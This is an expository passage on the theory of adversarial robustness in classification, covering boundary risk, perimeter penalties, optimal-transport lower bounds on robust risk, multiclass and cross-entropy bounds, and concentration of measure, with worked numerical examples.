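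In an example from Zhang, Xing and colleagues, inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the true label alternates between 0 and 1 on stripes of width ε, say ten stripes of width 0.1. The Bayes classifier follows the stripes and has a standard risk of 0. Its robust risk is 1 because essentially every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always outputs 1 has a standard and robust risk of 1/2, and no classifier has a lower robust risk. The gap of the Bayes classifier is 1, and the gap between optima is 1/2. The constant classifier has a gap of 0, so the whole gap between optima comes from its higher standard risk.

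Even when the gap between optima is large, an optimal robust classifier can also have the lowest possible standard risk, but not every optimal robust classifier does. In the earlier example with a single true threshold at 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the true labelling has a standard risk of 0 and a robust risk of 0.4. A classifier with its threshold at 0.7 mislabels the inputs between 0.5 and 0.7, for a standard risk of 0.2. The adversary can also make it err on inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, so its robust risk is again 0.4. Every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 gives a robust risk of 0.4, and no classifier does better. The gap between optima is therefore 0.4, but choosing the threshold at 0.7 instead of 0.5 raises the standard risk from 0 to 0.2. A claim that robustness reduces accuracy on some distribution should therefore say whether it holds for every optimal robust classifier or only for some. Pydi and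 Jog treat the size of the gap between optima and the difference between the two optimal classifiers as separate questions.

The identity assumes that an optimal robust classifier exists. Existence is less obvious than for standard risk, where one can choose the best label at each point separately. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) proves it for closed balls. One of its ideas is to discard parts of a region that don't help reduce the robust risk. Let A be the region with label 1, and take a point of A that does not lie in any closed ball of radius ε contained in A. If a label-1 input is within ε of this point, the closed ε-ball around the input extends outside A, so the adversary can already cause an error on that input. Changing the point's label to 0 therefore can't raise the robust risk. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry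 of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, proved existence for open balls under mild technical conditions.

### Boundary risk

The gap of a single classifier has a simple description. Every input falls into one of three groups:

1. The classifier mislabels the input. It counts as an error in both risks.
2. The classifier labels the input correctly, but its ball contains a point with a different predicted label. It counts only in the robust risk.
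3. The classifier gives the correct label throughout the ball. It counts in neither.

The probability of the second group is the boundary risk, R_bdy(f), so

R_ε(f) = R_0(f) + R_bdy(f).

Zhang, Xing and colleagues described this split in 2019 and used it to build TRADES, a training method that puts an adjustable weight on the boundary term. The split is exact, and boundary risk is another name for the gap between a classifier's robust and standard risk.

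Inputs that the classifier already mislabels add nothing to the gap, however close they are to the boundary, because they count as errors in both risks. The gap is therefore at most 1 − R_0(f), a bound that shrinks as standard risk rises. Because a small gap can result from high standard risk, anyone who reports the gap should also report one of the two risks.

### The probability that a ball contains both labels

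Boundary risk depends on the true labels, which makes it awkward to analyse. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work with two classes and use a quantity that does not:

T_ε(f) = P( f takes both labels somewhere in B_ε(x) ).

The boundary susceptibility probability, T_ε(f), equals the prediction-change risk, which becomes a useful measure when added to standard risk. Since T_ε(f) depends only on the classifier and the distribution of inputs, one could estimate it from unlabelled data. It is at least as large as the boundary risk because it also includes mislabelled inputs near the boundary.

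Their theorem compares each risk with the Bayes risk. Let E_0(f) = R_0(f) − R*_0 be the excess standard risk and E_ε(f) = R_ε(f) − R*_0 the excess robust risk. Then for every classifier and every distribution,

½ [ E_0(f) + T_ε(f) ] ≤ E_ε(f) ≤ E_0(f) + T_ε(f).

The proof treats each input x separately. Let m = |P(y = 1 | x) − ½|, which measures how far the label at x is from a coin toss. The Bayes classifier errs at x with probability ½ − m.

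If f gives the same label to every point in the ball around x, the adversary cannot change the prediction. As with standard risk, the excess error at x is then 0 if f agrees with the Bayes classifier and 2m if it does not, so both bounds hold.

If f gives both labels within the ball, the adversary can always cause an error, so the error is 1 and the excess is 1 − (½ − m) = ½ + m. The sum in the theorem is then 1 if f(x) agrees with the Bayes classifier and 1 + 2m if it does not. In both cases the excess is at least half the sum and, because m is at most ½, no more than the sum. Averaging over x completes the proof.

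Zhang, Peng and Yang state the result for Euclidean balls in the unit cube, but the proof uses only that x lies in its own ball, so the result also holds for other norms and in the whole space. The proof also shows that the excess robust risk is close to the lower bound when labels near the boundary are almost equally likely to be either class, and close to the upper bound when those labels are almost certain and f mostly gets them right.

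Measuring against the Bayes risk has a cost. Even the optimal robust classifier has a positive excess whenever the gap between optima is positive, because

E_ε(f) = [ R_ε(f) − R*_ε ] + [ R*_ε − R*_0 ].

Better training can reduce only the first bracket.

The theorem describes a tradeoff for every classifier on an interval where the more likely label switches from 0 to 1. A classifier that predicts the same label throughout the interval makes extra mistakes on unperturbed inputs, but one that switches labels makes inputs on both sides of the new boundary vulnerable. Zhang, Peng and Yang demonstrate this in a simulation with 400 training points on [0, 1]. The probability of label 1 rises through ½ at the midpoint but is very flat there, so predicting the less likely label near the midpoint raises standard risk only slightly. When they tuned the classifier's smoothing for standard risk, T_ε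 rose sharply as the budget grew. Tuning it for robust risk kept T_ε much lower and raised standard risk only modestly at larger budgets.

### Robust risk as standard risk plus a perimeter penalty

With two classes, the gap also has a geometric form. Let A again be the region that f labels 1. Robust risk is the probability of a label-0 input in the expansion A^⊕ε or a label-1 input in (Aᶜ)^⊕ε, and standard risk is the same with A and Aᶜ themselves. Subtracting one from the other leaves two strips:

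R_ε(f) − R_0(f) = P( y = 0, x outside A but within ε of it ) + P( y = 1, x inside A but within ε of Aᶜ ).

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray divide the right-hand side by ε and call the result a nonlocal perimeter, Per_ε(A). Then

R_ε(f) = R_0(f) + ε · Per_ε(A).

The name fits because the area of a thin strip along a curve, divided by the strip's width, is roughly the curve's length. "Nonlocal" means the quantity depends on data up to a distance ε from the boundary. Minimising robust risk is therefore the same as minimising standard risk plus a penalty for a long boundary, especially one that runs through dense data. Image processing uses similar penalties to remove speckle while keeping large shapes.

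Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a large area of the plane, and we measure risk by area. The true label is 1 inside a disc of radius 5 and 0 outside it, and ε = 1 in the ℓ2 norm. The true labelling has no standard error, but the adversary can change the predicted label anywhere in the ring between radii 4 and 6, so its robust error is 20π. Shrinking the labelled disc to radius 4 mislabels the ring between 4 and 5, an area of 9π, and leaves the ring between 3 and 4 open to attack, an area of 7π, for a total of 16π. Removing the disc altogether gives a robust error of 25π. Minimising robust risk therefore favours a slightly smaller disc. If the true disc has radius 1.5, removing it is better than keeping the true labelling, because the robust error falls from 6π to 2.25π.

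The penalty also smooths the boundary. For the ℓ2 norm, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray proved that there is always an optimal robust classifier whose boundary has no corners, even when every Bayes classifier has an irregular boundary. They also found a convex version of the problem, in which classifiers can output any value between 0 and 1. Thresholding one of its solutions at a fixed level gives an optimal binary classifier for the original problem.

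For a small budget in the ℓ2 norm, the penalty simplifies further. Let p(x) be the density of all inputs, regardless of label. Then

R_ε(f) − R_0(f) ≈ ε × ( the integral of p along the decision boundary ).

In one dimension, the integral is the sum of p over the thresholds. The two strips together have width 2ε, but the formula contains only one ε because only label-0 inputs count in the strip outside A and only label-1 inputs count in the strip inside. If each class density is continuous at the boundary, the two add up to p. Other norms multiply each piece of the boundary by a factor that depends on its direction.

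The formula can fail without the continuity condition. With the true threshold at 0.5 on [0, 1], p = 1 and ε = 0.2, the formula gives a gap of 0.2 for the true labelling. The actual gap is 0.4 because each class stops abruptly at 0.5, so the strips on both sides of the boundary contain only correctly labelled inputs. If the classifier's threshold is 0.7, only the strip above 0.7 contains correctly labelled inputs, and the gap is 0.2, as the formula gives. A classifier that swaps the two true labels also has its boundary at 0.5, but its gap is 0 because every answer is already wrong.

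Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, derived the perimeter's limit as ε goes to zero, including cases where the densities jump. At a jump, the limit uses the smallest penalty that an arbitrarily small shift of the boundary can achieve. For two classes that meet as in the example, this is half the penalty of the exact boundary. They also showed that, under suitable conditions, optimal robust classifiers approach the Bayes classifier with the smallest limiting perimeter as ε goes to zero. Even a very small ε can therefore favor one Bayes classifier over others with the same standard risk.

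How far the optimal boundary moves depends on its shape. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved that, within any bounded region, the optimal robust classifier differs from the Bayes classifier by a distance of at most order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most order √ε if it may have corners. They assume that the class densities are continuous and cross at a definite rate at the Bayes boundary. The two labels are then almost equally likely near the boundary, so moving it by a distance of order ε adds only about ε² to the standard risk. The classifier's own gap between robust and standard risk is usually of order ε. For such distributions, when ε is small, the gap between optima therefore comes almost entirely from the optimal robust classifier's own gap, and only a small part comes from its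 added standard risk.

### A worked example with two normal distributions

In the earlier example, the two equally common classes are N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. The Bayes classifier has its threshold at 0 and a standard risk of Φ(−1) = 0.159, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. We now add an adversary with a budget of ε = 0.5.

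By symmetry, we need only consider the class centred at 1. The adversary can make the classifier mislabel any input from this class that lies below 0.5, so the robust risk is Φ(−0.5) = 0.309. This exceeds the standard risk by 0.150, which is the boundary risk, the probability that an input from this class falls between 0 and 0.5.

No other classifier has a lower robust risk. An adversary can shift every input by 0.5 towards the other class, which turns the problem into telling N(−0.5, 1) from N(0.5, 1). The best classifier for that problem errs with probability Φ(−0.5) = 0.309. The threshold at 0 is therefore optimal with and without the adversary. The optimal robust risk exceeds the optimal standard risk by 0.150, and minimizing robust risk does not increase standard risk.

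The density of all inputs at 0 is 0.242, so the small-budget formula predicts a gap of 0.5 × 0.242 = 0.121. This is about a fifth too low, because correctly labelled inputs become more common farther from the threshold. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives 0.0242, which is only about 5% below the true gap of 0.0254.

The ball around an input contains points that the classifier labels differently if the input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which has probability 0.242. This probability is the sum of the boundary risk, 0.150, and the 0.092 from inputs that the classifier already mislabels. The excess standard risk is 0, so the excess robust risk is between 0.121 and 0.242 by the theorem of Zhang, Peng and Yang. The true value of 0.150 is nearer the lower bound, as one would expect when the two labels are almost equally likely near the threshold.

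The table compares this classifier with one whose threshold is at 0.5 and one that always predicts the class centred at 1.

| Quantity at ε = 0.5 | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.5 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard risk | 0.159 | 0.188 | 0.500 |
| Robust risk | 0.309 | 0.329 | 0.500 |
| Boundary risk (gap of the classifier) | 0.150 | 0.142 | 0 |
| Small-budget estimate of the gap | 0.121 | 0.120 | 0 |
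| Probability that the ball contains both labels | 0.242 | 0.239 | 0 |
| Lower bound on excess robust risk | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.171 |
| Excess robust risk | 0.150 | 0.171 | 0.341 |
| Upper bound on excess robust risk | 0.242 | 0.268 | 0.341 |

Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.5 raises both risks but reduces the gap from 0.150 to 0.142. The constant classifier has no gap and the highest standard and robust risks of the three classifiers.

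## The lowest robust risk any classifier can reach

If two inputs of opposite class are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move either one to their midpoint, so any classifier must fail on at least one of them. A classifier can label both perturbation balls correctly if the inputs are more than 2ε apart. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) call two inputs with overlapping balls adversarially indistinguishable. We will call them a conflicting pair.

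Each conflicting pair forces an error on at least one of its two inputs, but pairs that share an input can share the error. If a mislabelled photograph conflicts with a hundred others, for example, a classifier can resolve all hundred conflicts by accepting an error on that photograph. Pairs with no input in common force separate errors. The lowest robust risk of any classifier, R*_ε, therefore depends on how much of the data can be split into conflicting pairs that share no inputs, and finding that amount is an optimal transport problem.

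### The optimal transport theorem

Optimal transport is the study of how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Each coupling of the class distributions p_0 and p_1 is again a plan for moving sand from one pile to the other. The cost function c(x, x′) is the cost of moving one unit of sand from x to x′, and the optimal transport cost is the lowest average cost of any plan. If c is the distance between x and x′, the optimal transport cost is the 1-Wasserstein distance.

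For robust classification, the price is 0 if x and x′ are at most 2ε apart and 1 otherwise. Short moves are free, and all longer moves cost the same. The average price is then the share of the mass that the plan pairs at a distance above 2ε, and the lowest such share is

D_ε(p_0, p_1) = inf over couplings of P( ‖x − x′‖ > 2ε ).

For two equally common classes, both Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal and Pydi and Jog proved in 2019 that

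R*_ε = ½ ( 1 − D_ε(p_0, p_1) ).

The quantity 1 − D_ε is the largest share of the two classes that we can match into conflicting pairs. The factor ½ appears because each pair contains two inputs and a classifier is forced to get only one of them wrong.

No classifier does better. For any classifier f and any coupling, draw a pair with x from class 0 and x′ from class 1. If ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2ε, f fails on at least one of them under attack, so its failure probabilities on x and x′ sum to at least P( ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2ε ). This sum equals 2R_ε(f) for every coupling, because x always has distribution p_0 and x′ always has distribution p_1. Choosing the coupling that maximizes P( ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2ε ) gives R_ε(f) ≥ ½(1 − D_ε).

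To show that classifiers can get this low, Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem, which states that

D_ε = sup over closed sets A of [ p_1(A) − p_0(A^⊕2ε) ].

If a set A contains more class-1 mass than there is class-0 mass within 2ε of it, every transport plan must pair the surplus with class-0 mass more than 2ε away. Strassen's theorem guarantees that the least mass a plan can pair this far apart is at most the largest such surplus.

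Given a closed set A, consider the classifier that outputs 1 on A^⊕ε and 0 elsewhere. A class-1 input in A is safe because its whole ball lies in A^⊕ε. A class-0 input is vulnerable only if it is within ε of A^⊕ε, and therefore within 2ε of A. The robust risk is at most ½[ 1 − p_1(A) + p_0(A^⊕2ε) ]. Choosing A with a surplus close to D_ε brings this bound arbitrarily close to ½(1 − D_ε).

Pydi and Jog state their theorem for classifiers whose label-1 region is closed. Bhagoji and colleagues allow any measurable classifier and let the adversary choose from sets other than norm balls. They also prove that some classifier attains the minimum. The formula is still a lower bound on robust risk when the choice is limited to, say, linear classifiers or networks of a certain size.

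When ε = 0, only identical points are free to pair. D_0 is then the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two classes give to the same set, and ½(1 − D_0) is the Bayes risk. For N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), D_0 is 0.683, which gives the familiar Bayes risk of 0.159. Subtracting the two cases gives a formula for the gap between optima:

R*_ε − R*_0 = ½ ( D_0 − D_ε ).

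The gap depends on how much extra mass finds a partner when the permitted distance rises from 0 to 2ε.

At the other extreme, Pydi and Jog show that D_ε is 0 exactly when the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the classes is at most 2ε. The adversary can then move both classes onto a common distribution halfway between them, and no classifier beats a coin toss. They also derive a bound from the other Wasserstein distances,

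R*_ε ≥ ½ [ 1 − ( W_p(p_0, p_1) / 2ε )^p ],

but warn that it is often too loose to be useful.

The theorem also gives a simple check that a classifier is optimal. If its robust risk equals the lower bound from some coupling, neither the classifier nor the coupling can be improved. In the earlier example, inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the true threshold is 0.5 and ε = 0.2. Each class-0 input x between 0.1 and 0.5 can be paired with the class-1 input x + 0.4. The two inputs in each pair conflict because they are exactly 2ε apart, and the pairs include 80% of each class. No classifier can therefore have a robust risk below 0.4, and the true labelling achieves 0.4.

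### A matching worked by hand

For a finite dataset with equally many points in each class, an optimal plan pairs each class-0 point with exactly one class-1 point. Suppose class 0 has points at 0, 2 and 5 on a line, class 1 has points at 1, 3 and 9, and all six have equal weight.

At ε = 0.4, two points conflict if they are at most 0.8 apart. The closest points of opposite class are 1 apart, so there are no conflicts and R*_ε = 0.

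At ε = 0.6, the conflict distance is 1.2, and three pairs conflict: 0 with 1, 1 with 2, and 2 with 3. At most two of these pairs can be disjoint (0 with 1 and 2 with 3). The leftover points, 5 and 9, are 4 apart and have to be paired at a cost of 1. They hold one third of the mass, so D_ε = 1/3 and R*_ε = ½(1 − 1/3) = 1/3, which means every classifier makes at least two errors in six.

A classifier that copies the label of the nearest data point has a robust risk of 4/6, above the minimum of 2/6. Its thresholds are at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 7, so a shift of 0.6 causes an error on each of the points 0, 1, 2 and 3. Moving the threshold at 0.5 to 0.8 and the one at 2.5 to 2.2 protects the points 0 and 3. The adversary can still cause errors on 1 and 2, so the robust risk falls to the minimum. Both classifiers label all six unperturbed points correctly.

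The minimum number of errors equals the maximum number of disjoint conflicting pairs by the König–Egerváry theorem, an old result about graphs. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that their theorem is essentially the same statement when the space is finite.

In this example, R*_ε rises in steps as ε grows. It is 0 until ε reaches 0.5, half the smallest distance between the classes, and then jumps to 1/3. More pairs conflict as ε increases, but 9 remains unpaired, so the minimum stays at 1/3. At ε = 2, the points 5 and 9 also conflict, so all six points can be grouped into conflicting pairs and R*_ε reaches 1/2.

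### Lower bounds for image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues did the same calculation on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. From each dataset they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They computed the ℓ2 distance for all 4 million pairs of opposite class, marked which pairs conflicted, and used a standard routine to find the matching with the most conflicting pairs.

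They compared the result with adversarially trained networks. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used a small three-layer convolutional network with 99.9% accuracy on unperturbed images. For CIFAR-10, they used ResNet-18, a larger network with 97% accuracy. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent on the same data, so the measured error is only a lower bound on each network's robust risk.

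The networks made more errors than the optimal classifier would, and the gap grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training no longer converged beyond an ℓ2 budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet CIFAR-10 needed by far the largest budget before even the optimal classifier did no better than chance. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that its classes are better separated, but some of this may reflect image size, since a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many coordinates as an MNIST digit, which tends to increase ℓ2 distances.

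Under ℓ∞ perturbations, the lower bound on robust risk for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always 0 until the budget reached 0.5, which lets the adversary turn every image the same grey. For CIFAR-10, the bound was positive only for budgets above about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255.

For the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 (classes 3 and 5), Pydi and Jog found that the lowest robust risk on the dataset was still 0 at an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255. Every cat in the data therefore differs from every dog by more than 80 of the 255 intensity steps in at least one colour value. At the usual budget of 8/255, a difference of more than 16 steps is enough for zero risk, so no cat and dog in the dataset are close enough to force the errors that networks make on these images at that budget.

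Cats and dogs may not be this well separated in general. A classifier that is optimal for a few thousand known images only has to be right near those images, and it may do anything elsewhere. Suppose we draw 4,000 points uniformly from the 784-dimensional unit cube and label half of them 0 and half 1 at random. The ℓ2 distances between them cluster around 11.4, and almost certainly no two points are within 6 of each other. The matching therefore gives a lowest robust risk of 0 at ε = 3, but the true value for the distribution is 1/2 at every budget because the labels are random.

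More generally, the minimum robust risk computed from a sample is on average no higher than the true minimum. The matching finds the minimum for the particular points in the sample, and the classifier that is optimal for the whole distribution can't do better on those points. A positive result is therefore evidence of a real limit on robustness, while a result of zero is only weak evidence that there is no limit. For the same reason, the gap between a trained network's robust error and the bound includes errors that no method could avoid on new images, as well as errors that better training could remove.

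Pydi and Jog say that the minimum robust risk may be positive for the true distributions even where it is zero for the datasets. To get more informative bounds, they replaced each image with a cloud of noisy copies, normally distributed around it with standard deviation σ. They matched the images, then used the best coupling between the two clouds in each pair. With σ equal to half the mean distance between images of opposite class, they found that no classifier of the noisy CIFAR-10 images can have a robust risk below 0.25 at an ℓ2 budget of 3. Without the noise, the bound at that budget was 0.

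However, most of this 0.25 could come from the noise. With this much noise, two images at the mean distance are 2σ apart, so telling their noisy copies apart is as hard as telling N(−1, 1) from N(1, 1). Averaging over all pairs of opposite class gives a Bayes risk of at least 0.159 even without an adversary. The result is a useful warning about training with very noisy copies, but we can conclude little from it about ordinary photographs.

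### How fast the gap grows when classes overlap

If two classes are a positive distance apart, the gap between the lowest robust risk and the lowest standard risk is exactly 0 until ε reaches half that distance. If the classes overlap, the gap can start to grow as soon as ε is positive. How fast it grows depends on how the labels are distributed near the boundary.

Let η(x) = P(y = 1 | x), so that the Bayes boundary lies where η crosses ½. Zhang, Peng and Yang describe its behaviour with two numbers. The smoothness β limits how fast η can change: for β up to 1, the change over a distance t is at most a constant times t^β. The margin exponent α limits how many inputs have nearly random labels:

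P( |η(x) − ½| ≤ t ) ≤ C t^α for every t > 0.

A small α allows a large share of inputs with labels close to a coin toss. They also assume that the input density on the unit cube is bounded above and away from zero, and they restrict the combinations of α and β. For ℓ2 perturbations and αβ < 1, the largest gap between optima of any distribution in this class is then, up to constant factors,

ε^( β(1+α) / (β+1) ).

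If αβ = 1 and β is above 1, the rate is ε log(e/ε). In the remaining cases, it is simply ε.

| Smoothness β | Margin exponent α | Worst-case gap | Value at ε = 0.001, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | ε^(1/2) | 0.032 |
| ½ | 1 | ε^(2/3) | 0.010 |
| 1 | ½ | ε^(3/4) | 0.0056 |
| 1 | 1 | ε | 0.001 |

When β = ½ and α = 1, cutting the perturbation budget to a tenth reduces the worst-case gap by a factor of only about 4.6.

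The exponent comes from the tradeoff described earlier, between ignoring and following a switch in the more likely label. Suppose the switch happens on an interval of length h, where η moves from about h^β below ½ to about h^β above it. Ignoring it adds about h × h^β = h^(β+1) to the standard risk, and following it adds about ε to the robust risk. The better option adds about the smaller of h^(β+1) and ε.

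The worst distribution for a given budget contains as many of these intervals as possible, with h chosen so that both options add the same amount to the risk. This requires h = ε^(1/(β+1)). The margin condition limits the total length of the intervals to about h^(αβ), because η is within about h^β of ½ on all of them. The distribution can therefore contain about h^(αβ−1) intervals, each adding about ε to the risk. Multiplying these two quantities gives the formula above.

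For β = ½, α = 1 and ε = 0.001, there are about ten intervals, each of length 0.01. The total gap is about 0.01, ten times the gap from a single threshold. The worst distribution depends on ε, with more and shorter intervals when ε is smaller. A fixed distribution can have a much smaller gap. For example, the gap for the two normal distributions is roughly proportional to ε when ε is small.

When the input has several dimensions, η can be smoother in some directions than in others. Zhang, Peng and Yang show that the worst-case gap depends only on the least smooth direction, because an adversary can always perturb the input along it.

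More data can't reduce this gap, since it remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. In one dimension with β = ½ and α = 1, learning from n examples adds an error of about n^(−1/2) in the worst case. This equals ε^(2/3) when ε is n^(−3/4). With 10,000 examples, both terms are about 0.01 at ε = 0.001, again ignoring constants. Once ε exceeds n^(−3/4), the adversary adds more error than the lack of data does, and further examples bring little benefit.

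### More than two classes

With three or more classes, counting pairs is not enough, because more than two perturbation balls may share a point. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) starts from an earlier reformulation that accounts for this. The reformulation uses soft classifiers, which assign a probability to every label, and the loss is 1 minus the probability of the correct label.

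For each input x of class i, let g_i(x) be the probability of the correct label that the classifier can guarantee throughout the ball. If inputs from several different classes have balls with a common point, their guarantees can add up to at most 1, because the label probabilities at that point do. The lowest robust risk is

R*_ε = 1 − max E[ g_y(x) ],

where the maximum is over all guarantees that satisfy these constraints. For a finite dataset, this is a linear program. It also allows classes of different frequencies.

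Suppose three equally common classes each sit at one corner of an equilateral triangle with side 2, and let ε = 1.1 in the ℓ2 norm. The balls of radius ε around any two corners overlap, but no point lies in all three balls, because the centre of the triangle is 1.155 from each corner. A classifier that outputs one fixed label at each point can be correct throughout at most one ball, so its robust risk is at least 2/3. A soft classifier can assign probability ½ to each of the two possible labels wherever two balls overlap. The correct label then has probability at least ½ throughout every ball, which gives a robust risk of 1/2, the lowest possible. Soft classifiers have no such advantage when there are only two classes.

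If the budget rises to 1.2, the centre lies in all three balls, so the three guarantees can add up to at most 1. The minimum risk therefore rises to 2/3 for soft classifiers too, even though the same pairs conflict as before.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of classes. As one remedy, García Trillos and García Trillos discuss keeping only the constraints for small groups, such as pairs. Dropping constraints can only raise the maximum, so the result is still a valid lower bound on risk. But it may be too low. In the triangle at ε = 1.2, pairs alone would give 1/2 instead of 2/3.

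### Cross-entropy and other losses

Training usually minimises cross-entropy, −log of the probability of the correct label, so a bound for the 0-1 loss does not fully describe what training can achieve. This loss is never smaller than 1 minus that probability, so a 0-1 bound for soft classifiers is also valid for cross-entropy, but usually too low. García Trillos and García Trillos derived exact reformulations for a broad class of convex losses, including cross-entropy. For a finite dataset, the problem becomes a finite-dimensional convex program. Its minimum is a lower bound for every architecture, because the program minimises over all soft classifiers, including every network.

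The six points on the line show the difference at ε = 0.6. Points 5 and 9 have no conflicts, so a classifier can give them a loss of 0. Among 0, 1, 2 and 3, each neighbouring pair has guarantees that add up to at most 1, and a probability of ½ for each is optimal. The lowest average cross-entropy under attack is therefore 4 × log 2 / 6 = 0.462, compared with the 0-1 bound of 0.333. A network trained on these six points with a worst-case loss of 0.47 would be almost optimal, even though it would seem to have ample room for improvement if its loss were compared with the 0-1 bound.

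Smooth losses also allow an upper bound on how much the adversary can raise the lowest achievable risk. Suppose that moving an input by a distance t changes the loss of the classifier with the lowest standard risk by at most L × t. Pydi and Jog proved that the increase is then at most L × ε. The 0-1 loss has no such L because it jumps at the decision boundary.

### When a tiny change in the data moves the optimum

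The lowest robust risk under the 0-1 loss can change abruptly with the data. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example with three equally common classes, each concentrated at a single point of the plane: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The adversary can move each input by an ℓ1 distance of up to 1. Every two points are exactly 2 apart, and all three are within reach of the origin. The adversary can therefore move every input to the origin, so no classifier can be right more than a third of the time, and the lowest robust risk is 2/3.

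Moving the third point from (−1, 0) to (−1 − 1/n, 0) increases its distance from each of the others to 2 + 1/n, so it no longer conflicts with either. The other two classes still conflict, so any classifier must make at least one error between them. The lowest robust risk is therefore 1/3 for every n, but it jumps to 2/3 when the shift is zero.

The example depends on distances of exactly 2ε, where the adversary's options change abruptly. Two classes can produce the same effect. At ε = 0.5, the six points on the line have a minimum robust risk of 1/3, but moving the conflicting points apart by any amount reduces it to 0. Kim and Kwon also show that a sufficiently small change to a given distribution can lower its minimum sharply but can't raise it sharply.

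This complicates estimating R*_ε from a sample, since a sample is a slightly altered version of the distribution. Kim and Kwon therefore study an adversary who may move an input any distance but incurs a penalty, for example (distance/ε)^p with p > 1. As p grows, this penalty approaches the usual hard limit. They prove that, with the penalty, the minimum computed from n examples fluctuates around its own average by order 1/√n, provided that the dual transport problem has a unique solution.

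They also bound how far a classifier that is optimal for a sample of n examples can be from the optimum for the whole distribution. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) if the data have a finite third moment. For d = 784, halving it would take 2^784 times as many examples. The bound improves if the data are bounded and effectively occupy fewer dimensions, but it still applies to the softer adversary, not to R*_ε itself.

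## High-dimensional data and small perturbations

The lower bounds in the previous section come from inputs of different classes that lie close together. High-dimensional data can also be vulnerable because some distributions exhibit concentration of measure, meaning that almost all points lie close to any set of moderate probability. If a classifier's errors form such a set, then most inputs it classifies correctly are close to one it misclassifies.

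### Concentration of measure

The simplest example is the standard normal distribution in d dimensions, where each coordinate is an independent draw from N(0, 1). Take d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. A random point is then about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin, and two random points are typically about 78 apart. But the position of a random point along any fixed direction is still a draw from N(0, 1), so a hyperplane through the origin passes within 2.33 of 98% of all points.

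Bending the boundary or breaking it into pieces can't move it farther from the data. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set A has probability Φ(a) under a standard Gaussian distribution, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, then the points within ℓ2 distance ε of A have probability at least Φ(a + ε). Half-spaces, the sets on one side of a hyperplane, attain this minimum. For a set of probability 1/2, a is 0, so at least 99% of all points lie within 2.33 of the set.

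### From 1% error to 50%

Let A be the set of inputs that a classifier mislabels, and suppose A has probability 1%. Since Φ(−2.33) = 0.01, the points within a distance of 2.33 from an error have probability at least Φ(−2.33 + 2.33) = Φ(0) = 50%. In 3,072 dimensions, that distance is about 4% of the length of a typical input. If the distance is doubled to 4.65, at least 99% of inputs are that close to an error.

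| Probability of the error set | Distance that reaches at least half of all inputs | Share of typical length, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 3.0% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.6% |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 8.6% |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only doubles the distance. The distances in the middle column are the same in every dimension. High dimension matters only because inputs have larger norms, so the same distance is smaller relative to them.

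This calculation bounds the error-region risk, which counts an input if the classifier mislabels any point in its ball. The calculation doesn't always bound R_ε. Suppose the true label is 1 on a half-space of probability 1% and 0 elsewhere, and the classifier always outputs 0. Half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error, but R_ε is 1% at every budget because the prediction never changes.

We can bound R_ε by applying the inequality to each class separately. If the inputs of one class follow a standard normal distribution around their mean and the classifier mislabels 1% of them, an adversary with a budget of 2.33 can cause errors on at least half of that class. The earlier example with N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) meets this bound exactly, since a budget of 0.5 raised the error from Φ(−1) to Φ(−0.5). The numbers would be the same for two normal classes in 3,072 dimensions with identity covariance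 and means 2 apart.

### Spheres and bit strings

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) studies data on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radius 1 for one class and 1.3 for the other. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. For μ = 1% and n = 500, this is 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. For a given μ, the average distance is largest when the errors form a cap around one pole. In high dimensions, almost all of the sphere's area is near the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area must extend nearly to it.

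Gilmer and colleagues use the error-region definition, but every point on the inner sphere has the same true label, so their bound also applies to R_ε.

A small network trained on 50 million points from the two spheres with n = 500 made no mistakes on 20 million new points. An attack that moved points only along the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For an error rate of one in ten million, the formula gives 0.23, so the network's errors were not much closer than they had to be. In experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

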